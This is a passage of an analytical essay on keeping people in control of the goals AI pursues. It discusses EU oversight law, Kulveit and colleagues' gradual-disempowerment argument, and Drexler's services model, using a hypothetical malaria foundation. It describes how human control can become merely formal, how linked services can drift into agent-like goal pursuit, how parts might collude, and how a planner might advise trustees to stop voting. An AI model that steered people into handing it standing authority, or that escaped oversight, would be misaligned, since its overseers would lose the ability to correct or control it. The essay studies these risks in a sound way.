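The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive that Danaher discussed. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that another law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

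Article 22 remains in force while the EU considers changes to the GDPR. In October, member states settled their position on a package of changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Article 14 requires companies to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to disregard an output, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

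This duty does not apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight duties for the listed uses are otherwise unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

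Neither article does much to keep people in charge of goals. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, such as the refusal of a loan. A decision to put malaria ahead of pneumonia affects many children but isn't about any particular child, so Article 22 probably wouldn't cover it. Article 14 can require systems that people are able to override, but people may still not want to override them.

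Kulveit and colleagues support laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. A company has more to gain by evading these laws when it loses more by waiting for a person. A country that enforced them strictly might also fall behind one that didn't. The laws could still matter a great deal if they gave people time to find a more durable solution.

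### Owners, voters and the wish to choose

Owners have a strong interest in being able to redirect what they own. A shareholder might happily let an AI choose a company's products but would want to keep the power to replace the AI. But owners may never use that power as long as returns are high. Ownership can also become less important. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

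Voters can demand laws that keep people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would have less reason to listen if AI companies paid most of the taxes. They compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can become less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Paying everyone an income out of taxes on AI could weaken citizens' influence further, since they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

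That comparison may underrate the vote itself. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete hard for their support, because a pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that democracies still need workers, soldiers and officials, who might refuse to serve a government that ignored an election result. No known democracy could do without these people, so it is hard to say how much of a vote's power depends on them.

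Many people also simply want to make some choices themselves. Parents would probably keep naming their children even if an AI could pick names the children would like better. This wish is probably weaker when the choice is tedious or mostly affects other people, as the foundation's choices do.

People's wish to keep the role may also weaken once they see what AI can do. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment on ethical advice, people were less likely to choose a human expert over an AI after reading answers from both. But they were choosing an adviser, not giving up a decision of their own. A better test would measure how much money people would turn down to keep making a decision that mattered to them, when an AI with a proven record on such decisions could make it instead.

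### The pace of organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, which gives another reason to expect people to keep the role for some time. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count both as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

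Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. If the malaria foundation's AI proposed a hundred vaccines tomorrow, the trustees would still have plenty of time during the trials to discuss which ones they wanted.

Kapoor and colleagues also mention cases in which society has resisted AI that does a job better. They say that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but still meet opposition, and that some places ban AI from giving legal advice. They regret this resistance because they think it holds back progress. These cases are some of the best evidence that AI doesn't automatically get a role by performing better. Professional rules, habit and political opposition can protect human jobs for years, whether or not they should.

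But this argument is about speed. Kapoor and colleagues are asking whether drug testing can be made faster, and each delay that reformers remove gives the trustees less time to think. Slow change also protects formal control better than actual control. A foundation may need years to rewrite its rules so that an AI sets priorities, but its trustees could start approving the AI's list without reading it at their next meeting.

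### Signs that only formal control remains

Kulveit and colleagues expect democratic procedures to survive in form after they have lost much of their meaning. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI would advise them on which ones to pass, write the text and explain existing law. To detect the change early, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. They would also track how complicated legislation is, since people can't easily control laws they can't understand.

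A simpler measure is how much attention each decision gets. A board that meets for 20 hours a year can spend an hour on each of 20 decisions, but only 36 seconds on each of 2,000. If an AI brings the board a hundred times as many proposals and total meeting time stays the same, the board has lost most of its control, even if it still has to approve every proposal.

Other signs depend on which power people have kept:

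| Formal power | Sign that it is still effective | Sign that only the form is left |
|---|---|---|
| A board approves the priorities | A board with different values ends up with different priorities | The priorities stay the same whoever is on the board |
| Staff can stop the AI | They have stopped it and carried on without it | Nobody else could do the work, so they never dare to |
| Voters can replace the government | Policy changes in the direction they voted for | New ministers take the same advice and pass much the same laws |

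None of these signs is conclusive. Two boards with different values might both put malaria first because it kills so many children, and a new government may find that its predecessor was right. The malaria foundation could get clearer evidence with a small experiment. Each trustee would first write down how they weigh deaths against disability and newborns against older children. Half of them, chosen at random, would then rank the diseases before seeing the AI's list, and the other half after seeing it. If the first group's rankings followed their stated values, but the second group's all stayed close to the AI's list, the second group would have approved the AI's goals instead of choosing their own. One board is too small for a reliable result, so several foundations would have to pool their data. They would also need to repeat the experiment every few years, because the trustees' control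 could weaken as they came to rely on the AI.

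## What the services model becomes if goal-setting is automated

In Drexler's services model, people make requests and AI carries them out as bounded tasks. If the malaria foundation's trustees approve whatever an AI proposes, or let it choose the goals outright, AI makes the requests too. Each service could still work as well as before, but some of Drexler's reasons for thinking that the whole system is safe, and that nobody needs a more independent kind of AI, assume that a person is making the requests.

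### Which claims need people to set the goals

Much of *Reframing Superintelligence* is about engineering, and those parts hold whether people or AI make the requests. One example is Drexler's claim that AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Engineers could also still test a component on its own, compare it with an alternative, or limit the information it receives if a machine had chosen the goal.

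Drexler argues that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the more tightly they constrain it. Optimised components, he says, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That may be true of each task, but it doesn't limit the combined effect of a long series of tasks.

Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority over strategy because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He says this applies when they lack high confidence that AI will consistently choose as people would prefer. If they gained that confidence, they would lose this reason for keeping control.

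Automating goal-setting most threatens Drexler's claim that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". He says people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that services can do all of it. He means "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". In his view, anyone who thinks a general agent could offer more has either misunderstood the services model or rejected it.

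Deciding what to pursue is a service if the trustees ask which disease to fund next year and get an answer. A system that decides without being asked, and then acts on its decision, is harder to fit in. Drexler could stretch the word "service" to cover it, but then it would be true by definition that agents add nothing. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar point about the brain. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one, and the lobes together would still be as dangerous as any other agent. So the claim that agents add nothing has content only if a service waits for a request, and in that case an agent does add something, because it can decide what to request next.

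| Claim in Drexler's report | If AI also sets the goals |
|---|---|
| AI research can speed up without a system that rewrites itself | Still holds |
| A system can know a great deal and have a narrow task | Still holds |
| Optimising for a bounded task constrains a system | Holds for each task, but not for the series |
| People can keep strategic control at little cost | Remains possible, but they have given up the control |
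| A system of services is not a single agent | Depends on what links one task to the next |
| General agents add little value | Depends on what supplying the next request is worth |

### Four ways to divide the choosing

Suppose the foundation puts $10 million a year into an automated research fund. It could divide the choice of goals between the trustees and AI in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who supplies the end | What has limits | Safety argument that survives |
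|---|---|---|---|
| People set ends and priorities | Trustees | Time, money and scope of every task | All of Drexler's |
| AI sets subgoals under a human end | Trustees, though AI fills in what they leave vague | Each task and the annual budget, but perhaps not the end | Trustees can replace the end |
| AI proposes ends and people approve them | AI drafts, trustees adopt | Whatever the trustees write into the approval | A proposal does nothing until someone adopts it |
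| AI sets ends on standing authority | AI | Each task, and anything that law or the budget forbids | Engineers can test the parts, and outsiders can restrict the whole |

If the trustees set goals and priorities, they choose to work on malaria and ask for a vaccine whose protection lasts through early childhood. The services review applications, plan trials and report back. In a post written after language models had spread, Drexler calls an organisation with separate roles for planning, criticism and execution an open agency. The trustees state the goal in a prompt, so they can change it by writing a different one. A single agent with its own goal might resist the change.

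The trustees might instead give the fund one instruction, to reduce child deaths from malaria as far as possible, and let AI find the subgoals. Each task would still finish, but there would be no set point at which the overall goal was complete. Drexler's argument that a limited goal makes extra resources pointless would no longer apply, because more money could always save another child. Limiting the planning service wouldn't solve this, since a planner can work for an hour and hand over a plan for a century. But the trustees can restore the limit by asking for the three best vaccine candidates by 2032 for at most $30 million. They can also replace the goal if they dislike its results.

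If AI proposes ends, it might suggest that the trustees should also care about the wages mothers lose while nursing sick children. In *The Platform*, Drexler likens generated plans to generated images and expects people to examine and compare the plans and discard most of them. This is a good reply as long as the trustees do discard some. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan, the most effective resource the plan could use may be the AI itself. A planner asked how to run the fund better could therefore recommend, without any deception, that the trustees stop voting, and that proposal deserves particular suspicion.

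The fund's charter gives AI standing authority to choose which diseases to work on without a vote. The AI's power to choose the next goal has no end date, even though every project and goal may have a deadline.

### How a set of services becomes an agent

No service in such a fund has to be an agent with lasting goals for the fund as a whole to behave like one. Suppose it repeats these steps every year:

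1. **Observe.** A service collects disease figures, new research and the fund's accounts.
2. **Choose a goal.** Another service picks the diseases to work on and what to achieve against each.
3. **Allocate resources.** A third divides the $10 million among projects.
4. **Run services.** Specialised systems design vaccines, book trial sites and analyse data.
5. **Assess.** A service scores each project by the deaths it seems likely to prevent per dollar.
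6. **Choose again.** The goal-setting service reads the scores and picks the next year's goals.

The lasting goal appears at step 6, when the scores start to affect the next choice of goal. Whatever scores well then gets more money, so more of it gets done. If the fund stopped after step 5, it would have finished a job, as a translator does at the end of a page.

Suppose the fund begins by splitting its money equally between malaria and pneumonia. Each year it multiplies each disease's share by the average score of its projects, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. Malaria projects score 1.2 and pneumonia projects 1.0, only because malaria results come in sooner. After *n* years, malaria's share is

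1.2ⁿ ÷ (1.2ⁿ + 1)

Malaria's share of the fund is 71% after five years, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. Nobody decided to concentrate on diseases with quick results, and no service has that as its goal. But if the trustees reset the split to 50–50, the fund will drift back towards malaria at the same rate. Returning to the same course after a disturbance is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

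The goal persists in the scoring rule and the accounts, so the drift would continue even if engineers erased the goal-setting service's memory every January or replaced the service with a rival company's model. In his review for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander mentions the AI researcher Paul Christiano's related worry that AI will be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks or profits, than vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. In a loop like this, the objective criterion also determines what the fund tries to do next.

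If the score also counted new donations, the loop would favour projects that appeal to donors, and the fund would grow. In his report, Drexler anticipates that subgoals such as gaining resources can arise in systems of services. He calls these "tropisms", the biologist's word for movements like a plant's growth towards light, and says that such a system is not equivalent to an agent with a will. That seems right, but a trustee trying to redirect the fund would find the drift just as hard to correct as if the system had a will. Drexler also concedes that no clear line separates agents from other systems, and he calls for more study of how linked services might come to act like agents.

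Organisations behaved this way long before AI. In a comment on *The Open Agency Model*, a reader objects that corporations and totalitarian regimes are notoriously hard to redirect, despite having many separate parts and even when the people in them mean well. The malaria foundation has always pursued a goal over time by choosing its own actions. But as long as people do its work, enough of them have to want what it is doing, or at least tolerate it. An automated fund could keep pursuing something that nobody involved wants.

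### What an agent might offer beyond services

If choosing goals is valuable and a machine can do it, a system that chooses goals unprompted might be worth more than services that wait for a request. The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the market will favour systems that act over systems that only advise. For example, people would rather be taken to their destination than drive there with excellent directions from Google Maps.

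One of Gwern's arguments is about speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, making everything else instantaneous can only double its speed. As the machines get faster, the person becomes a larger share of the delay. Let *W* be the time the fund's services take in each round and *H* the time the trustees take to choose the next goal. Without the trustees, the fund could complete more rounds in the same period, by a factor of

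(*W* + *H*) ÷ *W* = 1 + *H*/*W*

If a round of vaccine trials takes 23 months and the trustees take one month to choose the next round, removing the trustees would speed up the fund by about 4%. If the fund instead paid for software experiments that take a week, and the trustees took a week to choose the next ones, removing them would double its pace. Drexler's view that strategy moves slowly enough for people to decide it is therefore much more convincing for vaccines than for AI research.

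Gwern also argues that a system becomes more intelligent when it is free to act, because it can choose which data to learn from and which experiment to run next. For example, researchers who check a clinical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the volunteers that a fixed design would need. Alexander has a similar doubt about the services model. People decide which books to read and whose advice to seek, and he wonders whether AI that cannot make such choices will eventually fall behind AI that can.

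These are good reasons to let AI choose subgoals but not final goals, since a trial that stops early still answers the question someone asked. Drexler can accept these reasons without conceding much, because a service can select its own data and experiments within a bounded task.

Gwern's more general argument would apply to choosing goals too. An agent can always decline to act and just give advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best adviser, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This conclusion depends on who measures the result. Suppose the best vaccine project is worth 6 to the trustees. A fund that is free to choose any goal improves its score by picking one worth 10 by its own scoring rule but only 3 to the trustees, half what they would get from the vaccine project.

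So an agent that sets ends, unlike a service, saves the trustees the time and trouble of asking, which matters little in slow fields and a lot in fast ones. It might also pursue better ends than they would have chosen, if final ends can be better or worse and the AI is the better judge of them. But the trustees could get most of this benefit by asking the AI to recommend ends and adopting them. Giving it standing authority to set ends would improve on that only when they would wrongly reject a recommendation or take too long to accept it.

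Alexander thinks that if services are less effective than agents, people will eventually face pressure to build agents, and he admits that he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Drexler answers that services need not be less effective. He is probably close to right about the vaccine fund. His answer is less convincing for trading or AI research, where the owners might gain a great deal by removing the person who makes the requests.

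### Whether the work can stay divided

Ngo argues that the services model faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one at a time and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He gives his own critique as an example of work that is hard to divide among services. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from essays and conversations, that changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He adds that systems trained as a whole had already begun to beat systems whose parts people had designed.

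Drexler's later post partly answers this. The roles in an open agency are divisions of labour, and the same highly capable model could fill all of them, for example by proposing a plan in one session and criticising it in another. This is much easier to believe now that a single language model can translate, write code and review a trial design. But that breadth also undercuts an argument in Drexler's 2019 report, that combining such varied abilities in one system would be needlessly complex.

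The other half of the dilemma remains, because every part is now powerful. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* replies that safety comes from the structure, so nobody has to trust the individual parts. To collude, the parts would have to cooperate towards a shared improper goal, and Drexler would make that harder by giving them opposing roles, different training and limited means of communication.

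That reply works best when people have chosen the goal. If the trustees have asked for a vaccine that protects children under five, a critic can object that a proposed trial enrols only adults. When AI has chosen the goal too, a critic can still catch factual errors and predict what the trustees would dislike. But if all the models share a mistaken view of what matters, the critics won't object to it, even if they aren't colluding. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to make similar choices, which makes this more likely.

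Ngo also worries about coordination. He thinks that combining services to do new tasks would require an overseer that understands the world broadly and might have to direct other services over very long periods. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use those services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would break the overseer into bounded services too, and that the two of them would then disagree about how well those services would perform.

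The research fund is an overseer split up in this way, into separate services for observing, choosing, allocating and assessing. This protects the trustees from a single system that plots against them, but not from the drift towards malaria, because the scoring rule connects the services. An auditor who examined each service separately would find nothing wrong, so someone also has to examine what the fund does over many years.

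Ngo expects companies to combine narrow AI systems into one anyway, once a chief executive can't improve on one system's strategy or another's execution. A company would then have no reason to keep its chief executive, and the combined system might have an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler writes in his report that people who build adaptive agents to make as much money as possible would pose "particularly difficult problems".

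*The Resource Frame* classes AI systems or companies that maximise profit as "contingent agency", a danger that better design and governance can reduce. If this is right, nothing about intelligence forces the trustees to give up choosing goals. But the services model doesn't prevent them from doing so, and its safety then depends on every later board deciding again to keep that choice.

### Goals that expire

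Drexler's ideas suggest that even an AI that sets goals could be limited by making goal-setting one more bounded task. Competing models could propose goals just as they propose plans, and other models could criticise the proposals. Drexler's report notes that people can adopt a long-term strategy without making a long-term commitment, because they normally revise strategies as circumstances and preferences change. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that an AI has no reason to resist correction when its plans already provide for revision.

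The foundation could apply this to its goals by setting each one to expire. Its charter might make every goal lapse after five years, let the fund then finish current trials but start no new ones, and bar the service that proposed the old goal from any part in judging its replacement. The default matters a great deal, because the expiry date is only a reminder if a goal continues unless somebody objects.

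An expiry date on the mandate limits an AI's authority over ends only if someone outside the loop decides what happens next. If another AI service decides on renewal, the loop gains a step, and the goal can persist through whatever rule that service uses to judge renewals. If the trustees decide, the fund no longer has standing authority and goes back to proposing ends for people to approve, with a vote every five years.

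Even then, a short mandate can produce a very long commitment. If boards renew a goal with probability *r* each time, it lasts on average for

1 ÷ (1 − *r*) terms

A five-year goal with a 90% chance of renewal each time lasts 50 years on average. That may be fine if the goal is good, but a new proposal will struggle to replace it if the fund judges both by a scoring rule written for the old one. The trustees would therefore need to let the scoring rule expire too, and choose a new one before they see which goal would score higher under it.

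Expiry dates would add little where the trustees already set goals and priorities, since the trustees can change their minds at any meeting. They would help most where AI chooses subgoals under an open-ended human goal, because they turn an instruction to do something "as far as possible" into a task with an end date. Where AI proposes the goals themselves, expiry dates would give the trustees a regular chance to reject them, but this helps only if the trustees see rejection as a real option.

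If AI both sets goals and renews them, only external limits remain. Drexler writes in his post on open agencies that a safe world needs systems that together make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve, and he describes regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups all taking part in the oversight of medical research. A regulator can refuse a reckless trial no matter who chose its goal, and a fund with $10 million a year cannot spend more. Such limits could keep the fund from doing great harm, but it could still spend forty years on the wrong disease.
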